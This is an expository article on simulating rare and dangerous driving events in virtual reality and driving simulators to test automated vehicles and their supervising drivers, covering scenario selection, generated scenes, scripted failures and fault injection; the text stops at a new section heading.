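# Simulating Rare and Extreme Driving Scenarios in Virtual Reality to Test Automated Vehicles and Their Drivers

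## Why rare driving events are studied in immersive simulators

In an immersive driving simulator, a person drives or supervises a simulated car in a computer-generated road scene, shown through a virtual-reality headset or on screens that wrap around the seat. Researchers and carmakers use these simulators to study what happens when an automated vehicle meets a situation that is rare or dangerous on real roads, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or a fault in the vehicle's perception.

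In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers at Delft University of Technology through one such event eight times each. A car steering itself along a two-lane country road at 50 km/h pulls out to pass slower traffic, fails to detect a motorcyclist, and begins to steer across the motorcycle's path. No alarm sounds, and the driver has a few seconds to notice and pull the car away. The road and the motorcycle existed only in a headset, so a driver who reacted too late would hurt nobody.

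The simulated car had driver assistance at level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while the human must watch the road and remains responsible. Levels 3 to 5 cover the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. The roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system make up its operational design domain. A level 3 system lets the human look away from the road but may issue a takeover request, a signal to resume driving. A level 4 system doesn't need the human to take over inside its domain, and a level 5 system would have no domain limits.

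Missing the motorcyclist is a silent failure, meaning a malfunction that the vehicle doesn't warn the driver about. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, write that silent failures happen when the perception software misses a hazard or the planning software chooses a path that conflicts with it. They think such failures are probably more common in level 2 cars than failures that come with a takeover request, although most research has focused on takeover requests.

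Giving drivers a few seconds to respond to a hazard is realistic. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's level 2 system, Autopilot, was allegedly in use. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 frontal crashes. The hazard was visible for under two seconds in 8 crashes, two to five seconds in 42, five to ten in 40 and ten or more in 19. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

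### What real roads cannot supply

Exposure, or how often a situation occurs per kilometre or hour of real driving, is low for any particular dangerous failure, so a test fleet would have to drive an impractical distance to observe enough cases. In *The Curse of Rarity (and How Simulators Can Help)*, Greg Stevens, research director of the University of Michigan's Mcity test facility, calls this problem the "curse of rarity" and weighs the probability of an event per mile against the cost of testing for it physically.

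Even when these events happen, the record is incomplete. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers Tesla's more advanced level 2 system, Full Self-Driving, in glare and airborne dust or fog. Investigators listed nine incidents among about 2.4 million cars. In further crashes found in Tesla's responses, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and failed to recognise that its cameras were impaired or to alert the driver in time. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's internal data may have led to under-reporting.

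A more serious gap in crash files is that they include only the cases that ended badly. A driver who spots the motorcycle and steers away leaves no report. The 82% above therefore describes only people who crashed, and it can't show how often an ordinary driver would have avoided the crash. Simulator studies also count the drivers who avoid it.

Individual real crashes are also hard to interpret. MPR News' *Safety advocates fear Tesla will face less accountability for car crashes* (2025) describes a death near Seattle in April 2024, when a Tesla in Full Self-Driving mode ran over a motorcyclist while its driver was distracted by a phone. The crash superficially resembles the Delft event, but the car's data indicate that it tried to get the driver's attention, and that the driver then pressed the accelerator and overrode the automatic braking. It is therefore not a clear case of the car failing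 to detect the motorcyclist, and no one can rerun the crash without the driver pressing the accelerator to see what the car would have done.

No ethics committee would let an experimenter send an unsuspecting person's car towards a motorcyclist, because it would endanger both people. A closed track with a dummy motorcycle removes most of the danger, but light, grip and the driver's own speed still vary from run to run. In a simulator, the experimenter can fix every value, including speeds, distances, timing and weather, and replay the same event as often as needed. A situation specified this fully is called a concrete scenario. Wang and colleagues used this control to change one thing at a time, which is not possible on a public road. They ran the same six silent failures by day and by night, keeping the road, the traffic and the timing of the hazards identical, and found that drivers took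 over markedly less often in the dark.

The simulator does not reproduce the surprise of a rare event. The Delft team told drivers that the automation was still in development and might cause collisions, and the automation then failed in every automated trial. Wang and colleagues gave each driver a practice failure first. Drivers in both studies were therefore watching for trouble, and people who have had months of uneventful driving will probably do worse.

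### The parts of a simulator

A driving simulator repeats a cycle many times a second. Sensors track the position and direction of the driver's head, and the display shows the scene from that viewpoint. A steering wheel and pedals record what the driver does. A vehicle model turns those inputs into motion, a traffic model moves other road users, and a model of the automation supplies its own steering and speed commands. The computer then draws the next image.

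The Delft apparatus shows how much each part of a simulator matters. The researchers used a Varjo headset, a steering wheel that can push back against the driver's hands, and CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. To isolate steering, they fixed the car's speed and removed the pedals, so drivers could not brake, which most people would try first. A simple controller stood in for the automation and followed a recorded path that the researchers had drawn across the motorcycle's. The simulation had no perception software to detect the motorcycle, so the "failure to detect" is a possible explanation for the car's behaviour, which is all the drivers experienced.

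Unlike an ordinary screen, a headset turns the view with the driver's head, so the driver can glance over a shoulder before pulling out. It also gives each eye its own image, which creates a sense of depth, and hides the laboratory from sight. Some headsets contain eye trackers, which researchers can use to distinguish a driver who never looked at the motorcycle from one who looked and trusted the car to deal with it. However, a headset narrows the field of view and makes some people sick, and the Delft study had to exclude anyone who needed glasses.

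A driving simulator is valid to the extent that people behave in the headset as they do on the road. It has relative validity if differences between conditions go in the same direction as on the road, and absolute validity if the measured values themselves match. For example, if drivers react later at night than by day in both places, the simulator has relative validity for that comparison. Researchers need absolute validity to use its reaction times as figures for real drivers.

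### Whose mistakes a simulation can reveal

In driver-in-the-loop simulation, a real person drives or supervises the simulated vehicle. In software-in-the-loop simulation, the real driving software controls the vehicle, with or without a person present. The simulator generates the data that the cameras and other sensors would record, and the software detects, plans and steers as it would in the car. When no person is involved, a computer can repeat the simulation thousands of times overnight.

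Putting a human driver in the simulation reveals human error. In 32 of the 218 failure events that Wang and colleagues analysed, about 15%, the driver never took over. The other 85% counted as successes because the driver turned the wheel by more than ten degrees or pressed the brake past a tenth of its travel. The simulator then paused and skipped ahead, so nobody knows in how many of these events the driver would have avoided the hazard. The experiment also could not have exposed faults in driving software, because the "automated" car replayed routes that the researchers had driven by hand.

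Software-in-the-loop testing can expose faults in automated driving systems, such as the level of glare at which a camera-based system stops detecting the car ahead, but it does not show whether the driver would notice the failure.

Some crashes arise from the interaction between the driver and the software. NHTSA's Autopilot review found 55 crashes in which the driver seems to have turned the wheel and switched off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the crash followed within five seconds. The software worked as designed, and the driver's small correction was natural. To reproduce this, a simulation needs the real hand-over logic and a real person who can misunderstand it. In a level 3 example from Stevens's slides, an object falls from a truck while the driver is watching a film. The car brakes and swerves by itself while also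 asking the driver to take over, and it is unclear whether the driver's grab at the wheel helps or harms. Stevens holds that only a dynamic simulator can test this safely and realistically. A simulator manufacturer hosts the slides, but the safety argument does not depend on that source.

### Four aims, and the evidence for each

People build these simulations for different purposes, and a result that serves one of them may be worthless for another.

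To find unknown failures, a test team runs the vehicle's real software through widely varied simulated scenarios and looks for any case where something breaks. One reproducible failure counts as a finding only if it also appears outside the simulator, since a flaw in the simulated sensors can make the software miss something it would detect with a real camera. Finding no failures is weak evidence that none exist, because the team may have tested the wrong scenarios.

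Measuring how people respond to a known failure is an experiment. The researchers choose the failure in advance, so they learn nothing new about the software. They need enough drivers, conditions that differ in only one respect, and at least relative validity. Both 2026 studies above are of this type, and George and colleagues say they were not evaluating collision avoidance.

Training studies test whether people improve and whether the improvement lasts. Faster reactions at the end of a session may only mean that the trainee has learned the simulator, so these studies need a comparison group, a delayed test, and ideally a test in a real car. *Virtual Reality for Autonomous Vehicles* (Aldoski, 2025), a short review of 35 references, reports faster takeovers after virtual-reality training but notes that long-term transfer to the road has not been studied enough.

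Supporting a safety claim demands the most, because it needs frequencies. In its simplest form, the expected harm per kilometre is a sum over situations:

harm per km = Σ (exposure to situation × probability of harm in that situation)

A simulator can help estimate how often drivers fail to take over, but not how often the failures that require a takeover occur in traffic. Suppose exactly 15% of events end without a takeover. If such failures arose once in a million kilometres, one would go unhandled about every 6.7 million kilometres. If they arose once in ten thousand, one would go unhandled about every 67,000. A safety claim therefore also depends on representativeness, the degree to which a set of scenarios matches the kinds, severities and frequencies of situations in real traffic. It also needs a benchmark, often a reference driver (a model of how a competent human would respond). These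 elements belong in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Finding a vehicle's faults and showing that it is ready are separate aims, though they are easy to confuse. Simulating ten thousand near-misses helps find faults, but does not show how often each one occurs on real roads. Aldoski nonetheless writes that by generating large sets of rare scenarios, virtual reality gives regulators stronger evidence that a vehicle is ready.

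### The research from 2009 to 2020, and the tools since

Riegler, Riener and Holzmann (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Virtual Reality Applications for Automated Driving*, searched five databases, screened 293 candidate papers and kept 176. They defined "virtual reality" broadly, to include ordinary monitors and the CAVE, a room with the scene projected on its walls. Only 82 of the 176 papers used a headset. The table gives their count by topic.

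| Topic | Papers | Using a headset | Levels 0–2 | Levels 3–4 | Level 5 or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface design and prototyping | 26 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Safety | 19 | 4 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Driving behaviour | 18 | 8 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Ways of interacting with the car | 16 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| External displays that signal to other road users | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
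| Passenger experience | 12 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Trust and acceptance | 12 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Navigation | 11 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Education and training | 11 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Simulator sickness | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Traffic simulation | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 176 | 82 | 89 | 28 | 59 |

The field had more than ten times as many papers on augmented and virtual reality in 2020 as in 2009. Work on automation levels 3 and 4 began only in 2015, when headsets became good enough for research. Little of the research dealt with rare failures. Automation failure is not one of the review's twelve headings, and the safety papers mostly studied warnings and drivers' awareness of their surroundings, largely in manual driving. Only four of the 19 safety papers used a headset. Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that their search terms may have missed some relevant work, because a paper on driving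 behaviour need not mention virtual reality in its title or abstract.

The samples were also small and alike. Participants were 29 on average, and about a third were women. Most studies ran a single session, and 45% recruited at universities. The median study had 28 participants, which is enough to compare two displays but too few to catch an uncommon human error. If 28 drivers each face an event once and all of them cope, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

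Since then the tools have become cheaper and easier to assemble. Aldoski estimates that a consumer headset costs roughly $400 to $1,500, while a research cabin on a motion platform costs $100,000 to $500,000 or more. *eHMI for All* (2026) describes one simulator, built in the Unity game engine, that serves pedestrians, drivers and cyclists. Drivers use a gaming wheel and pedals, and cyclists use a real bicycle with a fan for wind. *Simulation for All* (2025) is a step-by-step guide to building simulators for several kinds of road user. Mcity has released an open-source digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of its test site, and also tests complete real vehicles in mixed reality. Researchers now also record more from each driver. Wang and colleagues, for example, measured brain and muscle activity to compare when the brain response peaked with when the limbs first moved.

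Recruitment has changed less. The Delft drivers were students and researchers aged 23 to 36. Wang and colleagues recruited partly through campus mailing lists and had no participants over 42.

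## Choosing the rare events to simulate

Drivers in a headset study meet only the events the researchers chose. Wang and colleagues chose six silent failures and George and colleagues chose one, so neither study provides evidence about other failures. Researchers find candidate events in crash records, recordings of ordinary traffic, structured hazard analysis, expert discussion, search algorithms and generative models. Each source misses some events, so a team that relies on only one will have predictable gaps in its scenarios.

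### Records of crashes and of ordinary traffic

Crash records describe real events. California requires companies that test automated vehicles there to report a collision within ten days, and Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi (2025), in *Synthetic versus real*, collected the 603 reports filed by June 2023. They dropped 67 early reports that were hard to read or short on detail, and 254 in which a person was driving, which left 282. The form has boxes for weather, lighting, road surface and type of collision, but a simulation also needs speeds, distances and timing, which someone usually has to reconstruct from a written description. The reports also omit how much each company drove in rain or darkness. Only 14 of the 282 collisions happened in rain, but without the mileage, nobody can tell whether the cars coped well with rain or rarely drove in it.

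Researchers can also start from national crash statistics. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), a study of 232 people that used videos of simulated automated driving, drew ideas from NHTSA's list of common situations that lead to crashes. Its scenarios included pedestrians in the road, erratic drivers, construction zones and hydroplaning. Such a list covers ordinary dangers well, but it describes how human drivers crash. An automated car may fail where almost no human would, for instance by missing a motorcycle in plain view.

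Recordings of ordinary traffic supply the speeds and distances that crash reports lack. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios*, De Gelder (2022) labels what each vehicle is doing (changing lane, braking, driving ahead of another car), then searches for the combination of labels that defines a scenario, such as a car cutting in. He uses the cases he finds to estimate how speeds and gaps vary. He also estimates the likely error in that result to judge whether the recording is long enough.

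Traffic recordings contain very few of the rare events that such a study needs. The public dataset highD covers more than 100,000 vehicles, filmed by drones at six sites on German motorways. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) found 2,992 cut-ins in highD but no collisions or near-collisions. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty to the combination of two causes: dangerous events are rare, and each one depends on many variables. Recording more traffic therefore helps only slowly.

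### Hazard analysis and expert discussion

Hazard analysis starts from the vehicle's weaknesses. ISO 21448, the international standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm from a system that hasn't broken but isn't good enough for the situation. In the standard, such a weakness is a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it is a triggering condition. For example, a camera system that struggles to pick out pale objects has a functional insufficiency, and a white lorry against a bright sky could be a triggering condition.

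*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how analysts derive test scenarios. They define the operational design domain, list the conditions within it that could degrade the system, combine each condition with a driving situation, derive concrete test scenarios and set the pass criteria. The Safety of the Intended Functionality standard also suggests ways to find these conditions. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) applies several of these methods to a trajectory planner, the software that chooses a car's path, by examining its use cases, architecture, algorithms, dependencies on other functions and boundary values.

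This method can find failures that do not yet appear in any crash file, but the analysts need to know the design, and university researchers seldom have access to a carmaker's software. Even the designers will overlook some weaknesses. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that the standard therefore also requires a process for monitoring vehicles once they are on the road.

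Expert discussion is attractive for small human studies because it needs neither data nor source code. A group of engineers, test drivers and crash investigators takes an ordinary manoeuvre, such as overtaking on a country road, and changes one element at a time. They might make the oncoming vehicle a motorcycle, then have a van hide it until the car has begun to pull out. For each change, the group writes down what the driver could see and how long the driver would have to react. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, describe a more formal version of this approach, in which engineers generate traffic scenes from an ontology, a structured description of what can exist on a road and how those things relate.

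A panel of experts is good at identifying what could happen, but experts tend to think of vivid or recent events and have little idea how often any of them occur. De Gelder points out that safety engineers have traditionally relied on subjective expert ratings of exposure, severity and controllability, whereas his method calculates all three from data and simulation.

### Turning a cut-in into a concrete scenario

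"A car cuts in front of the automated car" is not detailed enough to simulate. The next step is to write a logical scenario, which lists the quantities that define the event and a range for each. Picking one value from every range produces a concrete scenario. The table gives an example for a cut-in on a motorway. The gap range comes from de Gelder and Op den Camp. The other ranges are illustrative, and a real study would take them from recordings made in its own operational design domain.

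| Parameter | Range | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 80–130 km/h | 108 km/h (30 m/s) |
| Speed of the other car | 60–120 km/h | 90 km/h (25 m/s) |
| Gap when the lane change begins, in seconds of travel for the automated car | 0.2–2.0 s | 0.8 s (24 m) |
| Lateral speed of the other car | 0.5–1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| Braking of the other car during the manoeuvre | 0–4 m/s² | 2 m/s² |

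These values determine how hard the event is. The other car starts 5 m/s slower and loses another 2 m/s every second, so if the automated car does nothing, the gap closes when 5t + t² = 24, which gives t = 3.0 seconds. If the supervising driver brakes at 7.59 m/s², the rate used in a careful-driver model in UN Regulation 157, they must start within about 2.2 seconds of the start of the lane change to avoid a collision. With a gap of 0.4 seconds instead of 0.8, the limit falls to about 1.2 seconds, and most people could not brake in time.

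Ten values for each of the five parameters would make 100,000 concrete scenarios. Steimle and colleagues cite a calculation that one example set of scenarios has 10³¹ possible test cases, which a reduction method cut to 120 million. The values also depend on one another. A driver who is much slower than the car behind will probably leave more room before pulling out, so picking each value separately can produce a cut-in that nobody would drive. De Gelder instead estimates how the parameters vary together in real traffic and samples values from that estimate.

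De Gelder and Op den Camp tested how dropping some of the many parameters affects simulation results. They kept the 362 highD cut-ins in which the other car was clearly slower and close. Because none had come near a crash, they simulated each one at ten starting gaps, from 2.0 seconds down to 0.2, with models of attentive drivers controlling the car behind. They ran every case with the recorded movement and again with simplified versions. They counted a false alarm when a simplified run failed but the recorded one passed, and a missed failure when the reverse happened.

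Letting the other car change lanes instantly takes lateral speed off the list, but this simplification generally produced many false alarms because the car behind had less time to react. In the example above, the other car needs about 1.7 seconds to drift far enough to block the automated car's path, and an attentive driver can see it coming. An instant lane change removes that warning and makes the event look harder than it is.

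Leaving out braking can do the opposite. If the other car held its speed in the example, the driver would have about 4.5 seconds to start braking instead of 2.2. De Gelder and Op den Camp found that adding a constant acceleration or deceleration brought the simulated cut-ins closer to the recorded ones. In their tests of a lead car that slows down, those that used the simplest descriptions missed many failures. They recommend requiring anyone who uses a simplified scenario to justify the simplification, and they also see value in replaying recorded scenarios.

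Researchers running a headset study can easily follow that advice because they need ten scenarios rather than a million. They can replay a recorded lane change in full and alter only the gap. The result is still partly invented, since a driver with a gap of a fifth of a second might have changed lanes differently or not at all.

### Letting an algorithm look for crashes

A search algorithm runs the driving software through a simulated scenario, scores how close it came to a crash, changes the parameters and tries again, keeping the changes that brought it closer to a crash. The score may be the distance to the nearest obstacle or the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course or speed. DeepScenario, a public dataset, came from a search of this sort. It contains 33,530 scenarios recorded with Apollo, an openly available driving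 system, in a simulated San Francisco, and 1,050 of them were collisions.

Searches are good at finding crashes but often find the same one repeatedly. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) plots 100 consecutive steps of an earlier tool, AV-Fuzzer, and most of the crashes are of one type. It proposes searching first for varied conflicts and only then pushing them towards collisions. It also describes Legend, a tool in which a language model turns high-level scenarios, often from accident reports, into logical scenarios for the search to vary.

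The crashes may also reveal little about the automated system. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a collision count combines software failures with crashes that no human could have avoided and crashes that involve movements no vehicle could make. Its method searches for collisions that are the automated system's fault, judged against a reference driver.

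Song and colleagues compared 1,049 of DeepScenario's crashes with the 282 California reports to see how closely the simulated crashes resemble real ones. They used the five attributes they could extract from both: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision.

| Share of collisions | Real (California) | Synthetic (DeepScenario) |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 5% | 49% |
| In the dark | 33% | 50% |
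| Rear-end | 63% | 41% |
| Sideswipe | 17% | 35% |
| With a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10% |

The frequencies differ widely between the synthetic and real crashes, and much of the difference arises because the search allowed only sunny or rainy weather and only two times of day, 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Song and colleagues then removed duplicates, treated each crash's attributes as coordinates, and measured the distance from each synthetic crash to the nearest real one. Of 24 distinct synthetic crashes, 17 had an exact match in the California data. They concluded that the two sets are similar, although the search also found types of crash missing from the real reports, such as pedestrian collisions in rain.

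That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. In DeepScenario, road surface depended only on the weather and road condition never varied, so the 24 distinct crashes are every possible combination of two kinds of weather, two times of day and six types of collision. A match shows that a rear-end crash on a sunny day has happened in California, but not whether the speeds, gaps or behaviour were realistic. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes are few, the datasets small and the driving systems different. DeepScenario's first author also told them that the simulator sometimes threw cars into the air after a collision. Such a search can suggest events for a study, but its frequencies should never be used to estimate how often drivers encounter those events.

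### Generated scenes and the Waymo World Model

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings such as video to predict how a scene will continue, including after the car acts. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced one for its own testing on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data (distance measurements from laser pulses) as well as camera images, so that it can draw on situations that no Waymo car has recorded.

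Engineers control the model in three ways. They can change how the simulated car drives, to see what would have happened if it had gone ahead instead of yielding. They can rearrange the road layout, the traffic signals and the other road users. They can also type instructions that change the weather or the time of day, or that describe a new scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, a car with furniture balanced on its roof and an elephant. The model can also convert dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded there.

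Waymo explains in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that a replayed recording is inadequate because the surrounding traffic ignores whatever the tested car does. If a car cuts across three freeway lanes and the Waymo vehicle swerves, the other vehicles should react.

The February announcement shows videos and describes them as highly realistic, but it gives no figures for how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar, how faithfully the scene follows a steering command, or how often results in the simulation agree with those on the road, nor any other accuracy figures. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026), which describes a system that generates tigers and horses on the road, does give scores for how closely the system's videos resemble real driving footage.

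A driving model can produce more realistic video and still be worse at simulating a manoeuvre, though. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, compared two openly available driving models, Vista and Epona. Vista did better on the standard measure of video realism, but it carried out the requested manoeuvre in only 33% of cases, against 54% for Epona. Vista's average position error stayed within half a lane width for 1.6 seconds and Epona's for 3.2 seconds. The cut-in above takes 3.0 seconds to reach contact, so Vista would have drifted too far by then. Oefinger and colleagues would accept a generated test as safety evidence only after someone had measured how well simulated results predict real ones.

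Simulating a kind of event also doesn't mean that the car can handle it. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026), a Chinese trade column on why world models get stuck at roadworks, reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis in May 2026 because some could not avoid flooded roads, and 3,871 in June because some could drive into closed construction zones. Waymo had shown a simulated flood three months before the first recall. The column argues that a situation covered in training can combine with real speeds, traffic and temporary signs into a new failure, and it does not blame the world model.

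For a headset study, generated scenes are most useful as a source of ideas. A language model can serve the same purpose with fewer resources by writing the scene as data for a game engine, as in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026). Unity runs each scene, and the system flags any in which the navigation software breaks a safety limit. The file that describes the scene makes the event repeatable, which matters in a headset study because every participant must face the same event.

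### Plausible events and extreme ones

More extreme events are more likely to cause a failure, but those failures matter less to ordinary road safety. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) accounts for both by estimating the probability that a measure such as time to collision drops below a danger threshold in normal traffic. An elephant on the road may make the software fail without noticeably adding to that probability, while a car braking sharply in rain probably adds more.

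Studies of human drivers also need events that some drivers handle and others don't, because otherwise the researchers learn nothing about what separates the two outcomes. The cut-in with a gap of 0.8 seconds is useful because only drivers who react promptly can avoid a crash. Its three seconds to contact are also realistic, since the most common range in NHTSA's Autopilot review was two to five seconds. If an event looks absurd, participants may treat the drive as a game, and researchers would then learn little about real driving from their reactions.

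A sensible compromise is to make one element extreme and keep the rest ordinary. In the Delft study, for example, the motorcyclist rode normally on an ordinary road, and only the automation behaved strangely.

### Selecting ten scenarios for a headset study

Ten scenarios is a realistic number to build. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes a "driver licensing test" for automated vehicles that uses 14 scenarios from an existing library to cover typical city driving. A team studying people can work in the following order.

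1. Write down the question, the automation level and the operational design domain. "Do drivers notice silent failures of a level 2 system on motorways?" already excludes most of the candidates.
2. Collect 40 or so candidates from at least three kinds of source, and note where each came from. Crash records and expert discussion are open to any team. Recorded traffic or hazard analysis should supply some of the rest.
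3. Describe each candidate in the same four parts: what triggers the failure, what the automation does wrong, what the driver can see, and what the driver could do about it.
4. Sort the candidates into a grid, with the cause of the failure on one side and the response it demands on the other. Choose from different cells, so that the final set doesn't consist of ten rear-end crashes.
5. Set the parameters from recorded traffic where it exists, and calculate how long a driver has to respond. Discard events that no competent driver could avoid, unless the study is about reducing the harm of an unavoidable crash.
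6. Decide in advance what counts as coping. A driver who runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck has broken the law and perhaps done the right thing.
7. Ask a few drivers who took no part in the design whether each event could happen, then pilot it and check everything else that the simulated car does. The researchers behind *What Did My Car Say?* had to drop three scenarios during analysis because the automated car had sped, crossed the centre line or failed to yield properly.
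8. Record a rough estimate of each event's exposure, including "unknown", for anyone who later needs to weight the results.
9. Divide the scenarios among the participants, and rotate them so that each one comes first equally often. If 60 people see three of the ten scenarios each, 18 people meet any given scenario, but only six meet it as their first and least expected event. If all 18 cope, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15%, and if all six cope, about 39%. A team that needs a failure rate for a particular event should therefore cut the list to two or three.

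## Making the automated system fail, by script or by running its real software

Once researchers have chosen the events, they need a simulated car that fails at the right moment. They can script the failure, so that the car misbehaves in the same way on every run, or connect real driving software to the simulator and see what it does. A scripted failure, like those in the two headset studies, tests only the driver's response. Running real software can also reveal unknown faults, because nobody sets its behaviour in advance.

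### Scripts, real software and a mixture of the two

A script has to cover everything the driver can see. In the study by Wang and colleagues, three of the four groups of drivers saw windscreen graphics that showed boxes around detected objects, the car's planned path, or both. To stage a failure, the researchers left out the box around the hazard or drew the planned path straight through the hazard. If they had left the box in place, drivers could reasonably have concluded that the car had detected the pedestrian.

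A script also has to respond when the driver intervenes, which a plain recording can't do. In the experiment by George and colleagues, the automation could keep steering towards its recorded path while the driver steered against it.

When a simulator runs real driving software, the software takes the driver's place, receiving simulated sensor data and returning control commands. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) describes this setup for CARLA. In *InterSim* (2026), a simulator of road intersections, a human's steering wheel and a driving program connect at the same point, so researchers can test both in identical traffic.

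A system's real software may fail in ways that nobody scripted. *CaRL* (2025) describes a planner trained by reinforcement learning. In CARLA, it often crashed when other cars ran red lights and often took wrong turns, most frequently by missing motorway exits. A researcher listing dangerous failures might have included the red-light crashes, but probably not the missed exits.

To show how a real car would fail, though, the simulator has to run the kind of software that drives one. In the *Simulation for All* simulator, a person supervises a car that follows either scripted behaviours or AI navigation in the Unity game engine. The navigation may surprise the supervisor, but its mistakes are not evidence of how any carmaker's product would behave.

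Real software is hard to use in a study with participants because it may drive for an hour without failing, or fail differently for each person, which makes the participants hard to compare. A practical compromise is to run the software without participants until it fails, record the failure, and script it from the recording for the headset study.

Researchers can also use fault injection, which means deliberately breaking one part of the software and letting the rest respond. They know the original error but not its consequences, so the method can reveal which errors the car tolerates.

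### Producing each kind of malfunction

| Malfunction | In a script | With driving software running |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Draw the car's path through the object and leave it off the car's display | Delete the object from the perception results |
| False object, needless braking | Command hard braking on an empty road | Add an object that does not exist |
| Lane drift | Move the target path slowly sideways | Misalign the camera |
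| Late takeover request | Trigger the request closer to the hazard | Hold back the software's own request |
| Loss of a sensor | Write in the behaviour that engineers expect, such as slowing down | Drop camera images or blank out part of the view |
| Confusion over who is in control | Change when the automation gives way and when it resumes | Run the real hand-over logic, with its sounds and icons |

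Changing when the script issues a takeover request by a few seconds can change the difficulty a great deal. Suppose a car travelling at 108 km/h is approaching a stationary obstacle. A request seven seconds ahead comes 210 metres from the obstacle, and one three seconds ahead comes 90 metres from it. Braking to a halt at 7.59 m/s², the rate in the earlier cut-in example, takes 59 metres. The driver therefore has about five seconds to start braking after the early request and about one second after the late one.

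A slower drift towards the edge of the lane gives the driver more time to react but is harder to notice. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so if it drifts sideways at 0.2 metres per second, it reaches the line in four seconds.

Whether drivers get confused about who is steering depends on rules they rarely know. In one of the Delft experiment's two modes, the automation stopped steering completely when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel, which takes only a light touch. Once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for more than a second, the automation gradually resumed steering. A driver who swerved and then relaxed could therefore feel the wheel begin to turn again. In the other mode, the driver and the automation both applied torque to the wheel continuously, so there was no handover.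 George and colleagues point out that neither mode represents the best current design.

The same problem appears in real cars, in the 55 Autopilot crashes where the driver seems to have switched off only the steering. To script such a case, a researcher needs to know exactly what the real car displays and what sounds it makes when the driver does this.

### Faults in the sensors and the computer

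The closer an injected fault is to the sensors, the more of the real software it tests. *PerturbationDrive* (2026) describes a tool that distorts each camera image before it reaches the driver-assistance software. The tool starts with a mild distortion and increases it until the car crashes or leaves its lane, or until it has tried the strongest level. The result is a threshold for how much distortion the system can handle, which is more useful than a single failure because engineers can compare it with conditions on real roads.

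A simulator at Warwick can imitate a sensor malfunction in a physical car by bypassing the car's own sensors and supplying signals from a computer model, according to Automotive IQ's *Safety-critical testing of human controlled software-based systems*.

Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, used hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the driving software runs on the kind of small computer found in a vehicle while a separate workstation simulates the road. This setup can expose delays and memory errors that would not appear on a powerful desktop machine. They report that, on an existing test bench, the car completed 97% of overtaking manoeuvres when 1% of camera images arrived too late to use, and 55% when 10% did. Over the same range, the success rate for following another vehicle fell only from 99.6% to 94%.

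The cameras supplied ten images a second, so losing 10% meant losing about one image a second. That spoiled nearly half the overtakes, because overtaking depends on a steady view of moving traffic. The bench tests also included bit flips, which change a 0 in the computer's registers to a 1 or the reverse. Errors in the part of the software that controls the car did the most damage, and errors in perception the least, probably because later stages can tolerate a brief mistake about what is on the road.

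None of these tests included a real driver. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) came closer by adding a simulated driver to openpilot, an open-source level 2 system. The simulated driver always reacts 2.5 seconds after a warning, braking hard for a collision warning and steering back for a lane-departure warning. The fixed delay makes safety features easy to compare, but it leaves out drivers who react in one second and those who never react.

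### Injecting false perceptions at one intersection

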